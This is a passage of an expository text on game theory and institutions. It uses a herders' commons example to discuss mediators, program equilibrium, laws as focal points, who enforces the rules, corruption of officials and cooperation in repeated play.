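In this model, no order both protects against a bad equilibrium and ensures that an efficient one exists. Someone who sets the rules for guarantees and tips would have to choose between these two benefits, and would want to know how well the parties coordinate.

### Mediators and programs that read each other

The herders could also let a mediator decide for them. Geffner and colleagues distinguish mediators who only send signals from stronger ones who act on the players' behalf. A mediator who only sends signals can help the drivers in Chicken by tossing a coin to decide which one to tell to go straight and which to swerve. Each driver then does best to obey. Signals can't help the herders, because overgrazing is each herder's dominant strategy whatever the mediator advises.

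A stronger mediator, who can manage the animals of any herder who lets her, can make restraint by both herders an equilibrium outcome. If both delegate to her, she restrains both herds. If only one does, she overgrazes on his behalf. A herder whose partner has delegated gets 10 by delegating too, 0 by overgrazing and −1 by restraining. If his partner has not delegated, his best reply is to overgraze, which the mediator does for him. Delegating is therefore never worse than keeping control, and the herders need to trust only the mediator, not each other. Experimenters have since offered mediators and contracts of this kind to language models.

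In program equilibrium, the players have no mediator and instead submit computer programs that read one another before they act. Suppose A submits a program that restrains if B's program is identical to it, and overgrazes otherwise. If B submits the same program, both restrain and earn 10. If B submits anything else, A's program overgrazes and B gets 0 at best, so B gains nothing by changing his program. The two programs are an equilibrium in a game played only once, with no payments or fines.

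Two programs that always overgraze are also an equilibrium, since neither herder can earn more than 0 against such a program. The test for identical text is brittle, because two programs that differ by a comma would overgraze against each other even if both were meant to cooperate. Geffner notes that simulation, which lets a player learn how another will behave, can also avoid the inefficiency of the prisoner's dilemma.

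### What all these devices assume

Schelling held that enforcement needs at least an authority that can punish and some way to tell whether punishment is due. The secret ballot removes the means of telling. A voter who can't prove how he voted can't sell his vote, and nobody can usefully threaten him over it. Disarmament agreements may lack both requirements, because a state may be able to hide its weapons and no court has authority over it.

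The models in this section assume that actions can be verified and agreements enforced. Jackson and Wilkie assume a court that observes every action. They mention reputation, deposits and the law as possible means of enforcement but model none of them, and they add that a real court might refuse to enforce a promise if the other side does nothing in return. In Geffner's model, somebody verifies after the sale whether the product was sound. A program equilibrium requires that the program a player shows is the one that plays the game.

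Ramírez and colleagues point out that an offer can bind if its maker leaves the money with a notary or puts it into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically. A smart contract can keep a herder from taking back his 2 units, but it cannot by itself count the animals in a meadow. A court's errors matter as much for promises as they do for fines. If the court is right only 70% of the time, the promised amount, like the fine, has to exceed 2.5.

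Myerson objects that relying on the state to enforce contracts takes commitment for granted, because something must also commit its officials to punish people who break contracts and no one else. Suppose B has restrained and A owes him 2. A could offer the judge 1 to rule falsely that B had not restrained, and both A and the judge would gain. The models give the judge no payoffs, so they can't explain why he would refuse the bribe.

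## The view that laws change expectations and not the game

Mailath and colleagues start from the fact that a judge who might take a bribe has options and payoffs of his own, as do the arresting officer and the jailer. They ask why two prisoners who both confess do worse than two who both stay silent. The law sets a longer sentence when both confess, but a judge can order a long sentence whatever the law says, and the jailers can carry out the order or refuse. The prisoners' payoffs therefore depend on how other people, such as the judge and the jailers, will behave.

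The players in the game of life are all people, present and future, and a strategy covers everything a person could do in every imaginable circumstance. Physics alone determines what follows from their actions. If enough strong people try to lock a man up, he ends up in a cell unless he has enough strength, weapons or allies to resist. Nobody can alter this game, because anything a person does, including buying a gun, is a move within it.

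### The argument, premise by premise

The equilibria of a game depend on what the players can do, what follows from each combination of actions, how much each player likes each result, and what each player knows. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite consider whether a law changes any of these.

A ban on theft leaves people's options unchanged, since everyone who could pick up a purse still can. It also leaves the consequences of actions unchanged, since whether a man can break free of the people dragging him to a cell still depends on their strength and his. The argument assumes that people care only about physical results, so that a month in a cell is as unpleasant without a statute as with one. It also sets aside anything people might learn from the passing of a law. Under these assumptions, the law changes nothing that determines the equilibria, so the game has exactly the same equilibria before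 and after it passes.

Suppose a law requires everyone to pay 12.27% of their income in tax, and everyone pays because they fear the penalties. Now suppose the law did not exist, but tax officials, judges and jailers acted as if it did. Anyone who withheld the money would still go to jail, and a judge who let them off would still risk dismissal, so each person would still do best to pay.

The herders' fine fits the same pattern. Suppose that it takes two wardens to collect the fine of 2. If only one turns up, he is beaten and the other is blamed, and each loses 1. If they act alike, neither loses anything. When each warden expects the other to collect, both do, so overgrazing brings the fine and the herders show restraint. When each expects the other to stay at home, neither turns up and the herders overgraze. Both outcomes are equilibria of the same four-player game. If the village assembly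 votes for the fine, the payoffs in that game stay the same. If the vote works, it does so by leading each warden to expect the other to turn up.

The same game also has stranger equilibria, in which the wardens fine only herder A, or fine anyone who restrains, because each warden still does best to act as his colleague does. A vote might lead the village to any of these equilibria, but not to an outcome that no equilibrium produces. If the wardens could never take more than half a unit from an overgrazer, an overgrazer with a restrained partner would keep at least 10.5, and no vote could make restraint the better choice in a single season.

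### Laws that people ignore and non-laws that they obey

If the argument is right, people can ignore a law that is in force, and they can follow a rule that differs from the written one. Connecticut banned the sale and use of contraceptives for many years, but shops sold them openly and no official intervened. Hindriks and Guala's *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* mentions a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. Nobody had tried to apply it for a long time when a group of politicians proposed repealing it in 2010. The paper also discusses an example from Greif and Kingston, in which many cars travel at between 65 and 75 miles per hour on American highways with a limit of 65. The police gain little by stopping someone at 67, and drivers know it, so the limit that people observe is nearer 75.

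In other cases, people did not follow the law as written. The United States constitution protected people from losing their property without due process of law, but during the Second World War the government imprisoned Japanese Americans born in the country and took their property, and the courts, including the Supreme Court, allowed it. For decades, in a large part of the United States, a black man who told a white man what he thought of him might well have been hanged for it. The hanging was murder under the law, but a jury would probably not have convicted the killers. Mailath and colleagues remark that an outsider would have thought that confronting a white man in this way was a capital offence. In California, people went on applying Mexican law long after the United States had taken the territory.

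Even the rules for changing rules are sometimes broken successfully. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argues that Americans have changed their constitution three times without following the established procedure: when they adopted it, after the Civil War, and during the New Deal of the 1930s. Each time, people came to treat the change as valid, and opponents had little to gain by continuing to resist.

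These cases show that passing a law is neither necessary nor sufficient for the conduct it describes. They don't show that official words have no effect. The internment of Japanese Americans followed government orders, so officials were acting on one official text over another. The ignored laws are also consistent with the traditional approach, which also predicts that people will ignore a law when they run almost no risk of punishment. The two accounts explain that risk differently.

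### Law as a focal point

The traditional approach, in which Basu's mining entrepreneur subtracts the expected fine from his profit, takes the probability *p* of getting caught as given. But *p* depends on what police officers, judges and politicians choose to do. *Moral Responsibility and The Republic of Beliefs* (Basu, 2022) argues that once a model includes all of them, "the law cannot change the game that is being played."

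Basu thinks the method of much law and economics is flawed because it omits these people, and that the flaw is most visible in developing countries, where laws often look good on paper but have little effect. One of his examples is India's public distribution system, which supplies subsidised grain. He reports that people diverted 54% of the grain from the system in 2004–05 and still about 44% in 2007–08.

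It is harder to explain why any law works. In a newspaper extract from his book, Basu finds it puzzling that "ink on paper" should change how anyone behaves. His answer relies on Schelling's idea of a focal point, the equilibrium that people expect one another to play because something makes it stand out. A new law is a public statement that everyone knows others have heard. If it describes an equilibrium, it can make that equilibrium the obvious one, as the vote on the fine did for the wardens. Basu quotes David Hume's 1758 remark that government is founded "on opinion only". Opinion here means what people expect of others, regardless of what they privately approve of. Basu illustrates this with Václav Havel's greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia, who displays the slogan "Workers of the World, Unite" in his shop because refusing could bring trouble.

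The value of *p* can be a result of the game, as in a speed-limit example from Mailath and colleagues. A driver who speeds avoids an inconvenience worth 1 but faces an expected penalty of 2*x*, where *x* is the share of drivers who keep to the limit. The penalty rises with *x* because a speeder is more likely to be caught when few others speed. A driver therefore gains from speeding when *x* is below one half and loses when it is above. There is one equilibrium in which everybody speeds and another in which nobody does, and the statute, the fine and the number of patrol cars can be the same in both.

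The focal-point account also has to explain whose announcements count. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite say a person has authority over something if, given how others respond to him, he can bring it about merely by speaking. In their example, an elderly Mafia don is too frail to hurt anyone, but the underling he sends to murder an informer obeys because he expects the rest of the gang to kill him if he refuses. Payoffs alone may not determine who has this authority. If three friends care most about eating together, any one of them could be the one whose choice of restaurant the others follow.

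Authority might instead grow out of experience. In the paper's model, three people must repeatedly agree on one of two actions without being sure which is better. They begin by following the majority. When the majority is wrong and one person dissented, they follow the dissenter from then on, until he is wrong and the other two are right. Better-informed people hold authority more often. If one person is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the group follows the first about 77% of the time in the long run. But the process doesn't always find the best arrangement. If all three are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, but the group follows it only a third of the time.

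### Guilt, duty and information

The assumption about tastes is the easiest to doubt. If breaking a law makes a herder feel guilty, and he would give up more than 1 unit to avoid the feeling, restraint becomes his dominant strategy without any warden. If avoiding guilt is worth only half a unit to him, the fine has to exceed one half instead of 1. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite accept that laws can affect people in this way, and call the power to condition feelings one of the foundations of civilised societies. They leave this effect out to study the traditional case. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, goes further and doubts that a theory of people who maximise utility can explain rules at all, since people sometimes follow rules out of duty or habit.

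A defender could put the guilt into the game of life. Suppose herders have always disliked breaking rules that their assembly has passed. The vote is then an event within the game, like a change in the weather, and the game itself stays the same. This reply keeps the claim that there is only one game, but it gives up the more interesting claim that a law is only talk. A vote that makes overgrazing feel worse changes the herder's payoff from overgrazing just as a fine does, and it can produce conduct that would not have been an equilibrium without the vote. Experiments with rules that carry no penalty could show how much laws work in this way.

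Private information also weakens the argument. In a second version of the speeding example, some drivers are reckless and gain 3 by speeding. The expected penalty is never more than 2, so they always speed. The rest are prudent and gain 1, as before. A third of drivers are reckless in good times and two thirds are in bad times, and the probability of good times is one quarter. Each driver knows only his own type.

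A prudent driver can infer something from his own prudence, since prudent drivers are commoner in good times. He revises the chance of good times from 1/4 to 2/5. If every prudent driver kept to the limit, he would expect the share of drivers doing so to be

2/5 × 2/3 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 7/15.

This is just under one half, so he speeds, and in the only equilibrium everybody speeds. Now suppose a court can tell good times from bad and orders drivers to slow down only in good times. A prudent driver who hears the order knows that two thirds of drivers are prudent, so he does best to obey if the other prudent drivers do. Reckless drivers go on speeding, but they also gain from safer roads.

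The court punishes nobody and changes no payoff, but it lets the drivers reach an outcome they could not have reached without it. One can still say that the game of life always included the court, its knowledge and its power to speak, but not that people could have behaved the same way without the order. A law that tells people something they didn't know can do more than pick among the equilibria they already had.

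### Institutions as equilibria

Other theorists had already explained customs and organisations in the way Basu explains statutes. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, solve games that have several equilibria. In 1981 the economist Andrew Schotter defined institutions as regularities in behaviour that all members of a society agree to, and argued that they are best described as equilibria of non-cooperative games. A pattern that some people could gain by breaking would soon disappear. Shepsle associates this view with Schotter and the political scientist Randall Calvert. North takes the rules as given, while they treat those rules as part of a wider equilibrium.

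The economic historian Avner Greif applied the approach to the Maghribi traders, medieval Jewish merchants who employed one another as agents abroad. In one equilibrium, merchants hire only agents with an honest record, and agents stay honest. In another, merchants hire nobody, because any agent would cheat. Greif argues in *Endogenous Institutions and Game-theoretic Analysis* that a rule can last as an institution only if each person finds it best to follow, given what he knows and wants. But a merchant can't work out from the situation alone which equilibrium the others are playing, so he needs a commonly known rule.

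Such rules also spare people calculations they couldn't do. Greif cites work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on players who meet repeatedly and don't know one another's payoffs. These players eventually learn to predict one another if each begins by giving some chance to what will in fact happen. A public rule lets people predict one another from the start. Any single merchant or herder has to take the rule as given, although it consists only of what the others do and expect. Greif's account thus explains why a model with an exogenous rule describes one person's situation well but the whole society poorly.

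### Must every model begin with some rules?

The economic historian Alexander Field thought that attempts to explain all institutions in this way were bound to fail. In *The Problem with Neoclassical Institutional Economics*, Field (1981) criticises the legal scholar Richard Posner's economic analysis of law and the history of western Europe by North and Robert Paul Thomas. Field argues that a general model has to take at least some rules as given, just as it does tastes, technology and resources.

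The example of the herders and their wardens supports his view. The explanation of the fine assumed that the village had two wardens and that people recognised them as such. A theorist could explain the wardens as the equilibrium of an earlier game, perhaps one in which the villagers picked two of their own men. But that game would need rules about who may take part and what counts as picking someone. Those rules would need explaining in turn, and so on.

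The game of life has only physical rules, which nobody chose, so in principle it stops the regress. But Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite admit that this universal game is too complicated to analyse usefully, and that nearly every application of game theory studies a few players and takes everyone else's behaviour as given. Their own speeding example begins with roads, police and a court. Field is therefore right about any model that a theorist can solve, though his opponents may still be right about the world those models describe.

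This solution has another problem. Physics and tastes allow both an equilibrium with fines and one without, so they don't determine which one the village is in. To predict what will happen next season, a theorist has to learn from the village's history what the wardens expect of each other. Expectations then replace rules in Field's argument as something the model assumes but doesn't explain.

### Rules in equilibrium

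Hindriks and Guala think each side is partly right. A rule that nobody has a reason to follow, like the French ban on trousers, is not much of an institution. But an equilibrium isn't always an institution either. Mutual overgrazing is an equilibrium when the herders meet for one season, but only because each herder does better by overgrazing no matter what the other does.

Their main example is a simple form of property. Two people come across a piece of land that only one of them can use at a time.

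| | B uses the land | B leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the land** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A leaves it** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both use the land, they fight and get nothing. There are two equilibria in which one uses it and the other gives way, but the players are otherwise identical, so neither has a particular reason to give way. Each using the land half the time at random is also an equilibrium, but each would average only 1. They do better by letting an outside event decide. Whoever arrives first uses the land, and the other leaves it. Neither can gain by departing from this plan if the other follows it, and if each arrives first half the time, each averages 1.5. Theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because a signal that both can see links the players' choices.

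Speckled wood butterflies do much the same. Males compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and when an intruder enters an occupied patch, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. Hindriks and Guala don't want to say that butterflies have property, because butterflies are born with one strategy and can't switch, while people can invent new signals and state in words what each person should do. On their account, an institution is a correlated equilibrium that its members represent to themselves as a rule. They call this the theory of rules in equilibrium, and build it on Greif and Kingston's suggestion that the two approaches are complements.

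They then extend it to the philosopher John Searle's theory that institutions rest on constitutive rules, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For instance, a piece of paper from the right printing office counts as money in the United States. Such rules seem to create something new, whereas a regulative rule, such as "drive on the right", only guides what people could do anyway. Hindriks and Guala argue that the two kinds of rule differ only in wording. For example, the rule that the first person to occupy a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use can be split in two, so that the first occupant's land is his "property", and whoever has "property" in land has the right to its exclusive use. The new word saves time, but anyone could delete it and rejoin the halves to recover the original rule.

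Searle replied that the account assumed the right without explaining it. The two strategies in the land game are instructions, "use it if you came first" and "leave it if you didn't". Nobody can derive a right from them, and an owner doesn't have to use his land. Rights and obligations give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. In Searle's view, someone who has made a promise is bound to keep it even if most other people break theirs, so the obligation can't be a best response to what others do.

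Hodgson raises a different difficulty, which is that an institution can be out of equilibrium and still be an institution. He compares defining institutions by equilibrium to defining birds as animals that are flying, when a bird sitting on a branch is still a bird. Institutions may produce equilibrium, but it comes and goes. Markets were violently out of equilibrium in 1929 and 2008 and were still markets. Hodgson would define institutions as systems of social rules that people use or could use, and would study equilibria as part of explaining how those systems work. His definition excludes the ban on trousers without mentioning equilibrium.

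By contrast, Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, argues that Lewis's equilibrium theory is the fundamental one and that Nash's notion of equilibrium suits it best. The land game fits this view because, if a theorist includes the order of arrival as a chance event, "use it if first, otherwise leave it" is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game. The economist Robert Sugden, whose work on conventions Hindriks and Guala count among the equilibrium theories, defends the equilibrium approach as suitable for what it was meant to explain.

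Hindriks and Guala (2015), in *Understanding institutions*, reply to their critics by stressing that simple rules of precedence are continuous with property, marriage and money. They add that a satisfactory account must leave room for different theories of how norms can override selfish desires. This concedes something to Searle, because it separates the question of why people follow a rule from the question of what the equilibrium is. Much of the dispute is about the word "institution" and doesn't affect any prediction of what the herders will do, but Searle's point about obligation does. If people keep to rules against their material interest, some behaviour will last that an equilibrium theorist who counts only material payoffs would expect to collapse.

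### What hangs on the difference

If officials enforce the law reliably, it hardly matters whether an economist describes a new fine as a new game or as a new equilibrium of the same game. For example, a study of how firms respond to a higher fuel tax can include the tax in the firms' payoffs and ignore the tax collectors. The two descriptions lead to different advice when enforcement depends on what people expect.

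Suppose that everyone is speeding in the example with the expected penalty of 2*x*, and a regulator who treats the chance of getting caught as fixed doubles the fine. The expected penalty becomes 4*x*, so speeding stops being worthwhile once a quarter of drivers keep to the limit, instead of half. But when nobody keeps to the limit, *x* is zero, so the expected penalty is zero whatever the fine. The higher fine makes the bad equilibrium easier to leave, but it gives no single driver a reason to slow down first. For speeding to stop, more than a quarter of drivers have to expect one another to slow down at the same time, so publicity and a definite starting date may achieve more than another increase.

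On this view, conduct may also outlast a law's repeal. If a statute put the penalty into the game, repeal should take the penalty out, and conduct should return to what it was. But if the statute only helped people settle on an equilibrium, they may stay there after repeal, as Californians did with Mexican law. Conversely, a fine can stop working while the statute stands, once the two wardens begin to doubt each other. Building a fence around half the meadow is also a move in the game of life, but once the fence is up, it stops cattle whatever the wardens expect.

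A law that people ignore can do lasting damage to a court's authority. In the example with prudent and reckless drivers, suppose safe roads are valuable enough that prudent drivers would be better off if they all slowed down, even in bad times. The court is then tempted to issue its order in bad times. Prudent drivers would obey once, see that two thirds of drivers had not, and ignore the court from then on. Mailath and colleagues show that a court that values each period at least two thirds as much as the one before does better to keep silent in bad times, which preserves its authority for good times.

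## Who enforces the rules

The two wardens collected their fine because each would have lost 1 by staying at home while the other turned up. Many officials face weaker pressure. Suppose a single guard watches the herders graze and then decides whether to collect the fine of 2 from anyone who overgrazed. Collecting it lowers his payoff by 1 because of the effort and quarrels, the money goes to the village, and he keeps his job either way.

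Once a herder has overgrazed, the guard loses 1 by fining him and nothing by looking away. If they all meet for only one season, the guard looks away. The herders can work this out in advance, so his threat to fine them isn't credible. Both overgraze and earn nothing, as they would with no guard.

The threat still supports a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the guard's strategy is to fine anyone who overgrazes, and both herders restrain themselves. A herder who overgrazed would earn 9 instead of 10. The guard never has to fine anyone, so he can't gain by changing his strategy. All three are playing best replies, although the herders obey only for fear of a fine that the guard wouldn't collect if one of them did overgraze.

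Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965. A subgame is everything that can still happen from a point at which all the players know what has happened so far. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a combination of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. One subgame begins after A has overgrazed and B has restrained. Only the guard has a move left, and his best move is to look away, so a strategy of fining A there fails the test. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, both herders overgraze and the guard fines nobody.

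Selten shared the 1994 prize in economics with Nash and John Harsanyi. In the *Award ceremony speech*, Karl-Göran Mäler explained that Selten had sharpened predictions by excluding equilibria that rest on empty threats or promises. In *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, Gul (1997) lists credibility, equilibrium and asymmetric information as the three most important ideas in non-cooperative game theory.

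The village could make the threat credible by letting the guard keep the fines, as Törbel let its official keep half. He would then gain 2 − 1 = 1 from each overgrazer he caught, but he would lose that income whenever the threat worked. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* argues that enforcers who earn a reward for each detection may not watch closely, because strong deterrence cuts their revenue. Suppose the herders can see how closely the guard watches. If he would catch more than half of all overgrazing, both restrain and he earns nothing. If he would catch slightly less than half, both overgraze. He then earns almost 1 a season on average, and each herder loses almost 1, which leaves the herders worse off than with no guard.

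### Legal games and true games

Hurwicz generalizes the gap between a guard's orders and his conduct by distinguishing a legal game from a true game. The legal game contains only the moves that the rules permit. The true game also includes every forbidden move that the players could make, with its actual consequences. Legislators want people to play the legal game, but people choose from all the moves in the true one. In the village's legal game, the guard can only fine those who overgraze. In the true game, he can also stay in bed, take a bribe or fine someone who did not overgraze.

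Hurwicz rejects some economists' claim that a Nash equilibrium needs no enforcement. They argue that nobody gains by deviating alone and that players in a non-cooperative game can't collude, but this compares the equilibrium only with other legal strategies. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values the object at 100 and his only rival has bid 60. His best legal bid is 100, which wins the object for 60 and leaves him a gain of 40. If he can pay a porter 10 to lose the rival's envelope, he gets the object for nothing and gains 90. The seller therefore has to guard the envelopes, even though honest bidding is an equilibrium of the legal game.

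The argument also assumes that somebody turns choices into outcomes. Hurwicz therefore uses "implementation" more broadly than Maskin, who asked whether a mechanism's equilibria lead to the outcomes the designer wants. For Hurwicz, implementing a pension system also means passing the legislation, raising the money, and checking who is entitled to payment. He cites Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a possible case of rules that a particular society could not implement, given what its members wanted.

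### Guards for the guards

The village could hire an overseer to fine the guard 2 whenever he looks away. The guard would rather spend 1 on collecting a herder's fine than lose 2. But if fining the guard costs the overseer 1, the overseer will look away too, unless a magistrate threatens him. However long the chain is, the person at the top has nobody above him and does nothing. The person below him then has nothing to fear and does nothing either, and so on down to the herders, who overgraze.

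Hurwicz takes this problem from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. If every guard needs another guard, enforcement seems impossible, because the supply of guards is limited. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz thinks both views are too simple, since societies enforce many of their rules, though imperfectly, and he describes several ways to end the chain of guards.

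A physical device can replace a guard. Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and some tribes in Washington state used to leave offenders on an island too far from shore for them to swim back. Once the device is in place, nobody has to decide whether a punishment is worth the trouble. But somebody still has to maintain the spikes or row the offender to the island, so a device reduces the need for willing enforcers but doesn't eliminate it.

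Another possibility is that some people want others to keep the rules. Hurwicz calls them intervenors if they also have the power, money or standing to influence the officials below them. A guard who would give up more than 1 unit to avoid letting an overgrazer go free will collect the fine, even in a single season. The chain needs only one such person. If the overseer is an intervenor, for example, a selfish guard will do his job to avoid being fined.

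Economists are wary of this solution. Myerson (2004), in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, points out that virtually any institution would work better if everyone in it cared only about the common good, so assuming such motives makes questions of reform trivial. Hurwicz claims only that some people, the intervenors, have such motives. He thinks they may be rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them.

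Elections can work even if everybody is selfish. Suppose the overseer's office is worth 5 to him, and the villagers vote out any overseer who tolerates a lazy guard. He then gains by spending 1 to punish the guard and keep his office. The chain becomes a circle, with the guard watching the villagers, the villagers watching the overseer, and the overseer watching the guard. The villagers have a reason to vote this way because they benefit from enforcement, but each may leave it to the others to find out what the overseer has been doing.

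Ambition can have a similar effect on officials who don't face voters. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials, also unelected, set up a sting that led to arrests. The sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame, so their conduct is consistent with self-interest. The case shows that a chain of dishonest officials can end, but Hurwicz doesn't claim that it always will.

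### Rules that hold while others obey them

The rules of a game usually leave players some freedom, so enforcement has to keep them within a set of legal strategies without determining which ones they choose. Two chess players, for example, could grab each other's kings, but they refrain because cheating would damage their reputations. Theorists sometimes explain this by calling a game an equilibrium of a larger game. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, objects that an equilibrium of the larger game would also specify every move on the chessboard.

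Hurwicz's strong test of enforcement requires some legal strategy to dominate every illegal one, so that each player does best to obey whatever the others do. Hurwicz thought this too demanding, because a normally law-abiding person may not gain by obeying when everyone else is breaking the law. Myerson therefore requires only that obedience be best while the others obey. Let *C*ᵢ be the legal strategies of player *i*. The legal game is enforceable if, for every player *i*, every combination *c*₋ᵢ of legal strategies for the others, and every illegal strategy *d*ᵢ, there is some *c*ᵢ in *C*ᵢ such that

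*U*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ, *c*₋ᵢ) > *U*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ, *c*₋ᵢ).

A parking example from *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) shows how the tests differ. Two drivers can each pay for parking or park without paying in one of three places on an inspector's round. The inspector always catches a lone offender, but if both drivers offend, he fines only one. The driver who parks just after the other on the inspector's route has a one-in-three chance of being fined.

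Suppose parking costs 2 and the fine is 5. If the other driver pays, not paying costs 5, so paying is better. If the other driver doesn't pay, parking just after him without paying costs 5/3 on average, which is less than the fee. The rule therefore passes Myerson's test but fails Hurwicz's strong one. Paying is dominant, meaning better whatever the other driver does, only when the fine exceeds 6, three times the fee. Whether the fine is 5 or above 6, both drivers pay if each expects the other to.

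More than one set of rules can pass the weaker test in the same true game. Myerson's 2004 paper takes up Basu's question of why a passenger visiting a city for one day pays the taxi driver after getting out. Pointing to a policeman doesn't answer it, because we would then have to explain why he arrests passengers who refuse to pay but not pedestrians who refuse to pay. Myerson supposes that the $20 fare has fallen on the ground between driver and passenger, with nobody else around. Each can claim it or leave, and if both claim it, they quarrel and each loses, say, 1.

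| | Passenger claims | Passenger leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver claims** | −1, −1 | 20, 0 |
| **Driver leaves** | 0, 20 | 0, 0 |

If the rule is that the money belongs to the driver, he must claim it and the passenger must leave. When the passenger leaves, the driver gets 20 by claiming and nothing by leaving. When the driver claims, the passenger loses 1 by claiming and nothing by leaving. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so it is enforceable, and so is the opposite rule by the same reasoning. People can therefore give the money to a driver who has provided a ride and to a pedestrian who has dropped it, although the payoffs are the same in both cases.

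Without a shared rule, the two can keep quarrelling minute after minute. In one equilibrium, each has a 1 in 21 chance of giving up every minute. The quarrel then lasts just under ten minutes on average and costs the two together as much as the money is worth. Any shared rule avoids this waste, but the rule need not be fair. Myerson notes that there can also be an equilibrium in which a bully always claims everything and everyone expects this.

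Myerson considers it a strength of the weaker test that more than one set of rules can pass it. A constitution's rules are written words, and anyone could write different ones. Which set counts as the constitution, and which as treason, depends on what people expect one another to accept. If only one set could pass the test, culture and tradition would have no role.

Trockel and Haake (2017), in *Thoughts on Social Design*, object that players may move together to an illegal equilibrium that suits them better. For example, two officials might each get 2 if both follow the old constitution, 3 if both follow a new one, and nothing if they differ. The old constitution is enforceable because neither official gains by abandoning it alone, but both gain by abandoning it together. People may not mind if the new constitution is better for everyone, but the objection is more serious if the guard and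 the overseer agree to share bribes at the herders' expense. Trockel and Haake want people to be confident that anyone who breaks the law will be punished, whatever the others do.

They also point out that some rules don't divide each person's moves into legal and illegal ones. If a committee can decide only when at least half its members attend, one member may lawfully stay away, but most may not do so at once. To describe such rules, they use the economist Gérard Debreu's 1952 model of a social system, in which what one person may do depends on what the others are doing.

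### The price of an honest official

Officials can profit from abusing their power in ways that are hard to detect. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, worked out how large a reward is needed to deter them. Suppose an official could gain 5 by abusing his office and has a 0.1 chance of being caught, in which case he would keep the 5 but lose a reward *R*. Abuse then brings him 5 − 0.1*R* on average, so honesty is at least as good only if *R* is 50 or more. In general, the reward must be at least the gain from abuse divided by the chance of detection. Doubling the chance of detection to 0.2 would halve the required reward to 25.

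As with the herders' fines, mistaken punishment weakens deterrence. If an honest official also has a 0.05 chance of losing his reward, abuse raises that chance by only 0.05, so the reward has to be at least 100.

In Becker and Stigler's theory, the state can also recover the cost. Since the office is worth so much, a candidate should be willing to post a bond of 50, which he gets back when he retires if nobody has found evidence of abuse. Myerson explains that this tempts whoever judges the officials, because a leader who falsely convicts an official can keep the bond and sell the office again. Ordinary businesses can take such disputes to court, but the highest officials of a state have no higher court to appeal to.

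Hurwicz proposes a circle of guards in which the first guards the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the last. Myerson argues that the guards have to judge one another together, because each must know how the others have kept watch. They can form a court that hears any accusation against a member. If their leader punishes a member unjustly, the others stop trusting his promises and begin to abuse their own power, which would threaten his rule.

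Myerson's model of a provincial governor shows why a leader needs such witnesses. Crises happen even when the governor is honest, but corruption raises the expected number a year from *α* to *β*. It also brings her a hidden income of *γ* a year. To deter corruption, each crisis must reduce the value of her future rewards by *γ*/(*β* − *α*) on average. If *γ* is 5, *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.6, the reduction must be 10.

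Suppose a subordinate could gain 20 by rebelling, so the rewards the leader owes her must never fall below 20. Each crisis carries a penalty of 10, so her rewards must be worth at least 30 before any crisis. If a crisis occurs when they are worth 36, the leader can't just reduce them to 26, because another crisis would bring them down to 16. He instead holds a trial that sets her rewards at 30 with probability 26/30 and otherwise dismisses her with nothing. Her expected reward is 26, more than she could gain by rebelling, so she is willing to come to court.

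The leader would always prefer to dismiss her, because he could then sell the office. Other high officials therefore have to watch the trial and make sure she gets her chance of reinstatement. Myerson uses this to explain why rulers throughout history have kept courts and councils, and why members of a ruling group are often relatives or old friends. The arrangement protects officials from their leader, but it protects the herders only if the group also treats cheating them as an abuse of office.

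### Repetition without a guard

The herders may not need officials if they meet season after season. Under the conditional plan, each restrains until his partner overgrazes and then overgrazes for good. The plan was an equilibrium when the chance of another season was at least one in eleven. Impatience has the same effect as doubt about another season, so the discount factor *δ*, the weight a herder gives to next season's profit compared with the same profit now, covers both. The plan works if *δ* is at least 1/11, because lasting restraint, worth 10/(1 − *δ*), then brings at least as much as the 11 from a breach.

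This threat is credible, unlike the guard's. After a breach, each herder expects the other to overgraze, so carrying out the punishment is in his own interest, and the strategies are subgame perfect. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves a similar result for two agents who have agreed on a contract and play the same game endlessly. If they are patient enough, complying can be rational even without an outside enforcer. The proof assumes that both agents learn at the end of each round whether either has broken the contract.

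A herder gains more from overgrazing the longer it goes unnoticed. If his partner takes two seasons to find out instead of one, *δ* has to be at least √(1/11), or about 0.30. If it takes ten seasons, *δ* has to be at least about 0.79. Restraint also requires that the herders not know which season will be their last. Both would overgraze in a known final season, so neither would have anything to lose by overgrazing in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

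Forgiveness is another difficulty. After a breach, both herders would do better to start again than to overgraze for ever. If they can talk, they may agree to start again, and a herder who expects forgiveness has less reason to limit grazing before any breach.

The herders' result is an example of the folk theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that if players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain any average payoffs that are possible in the game and that give each player more than he could guarantee himself however the others treated him. Gul credits James Friedman in 1971, and Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley in 1976, with the first papers to show that repetition allows both higher and lower payoffs than a single meeting.

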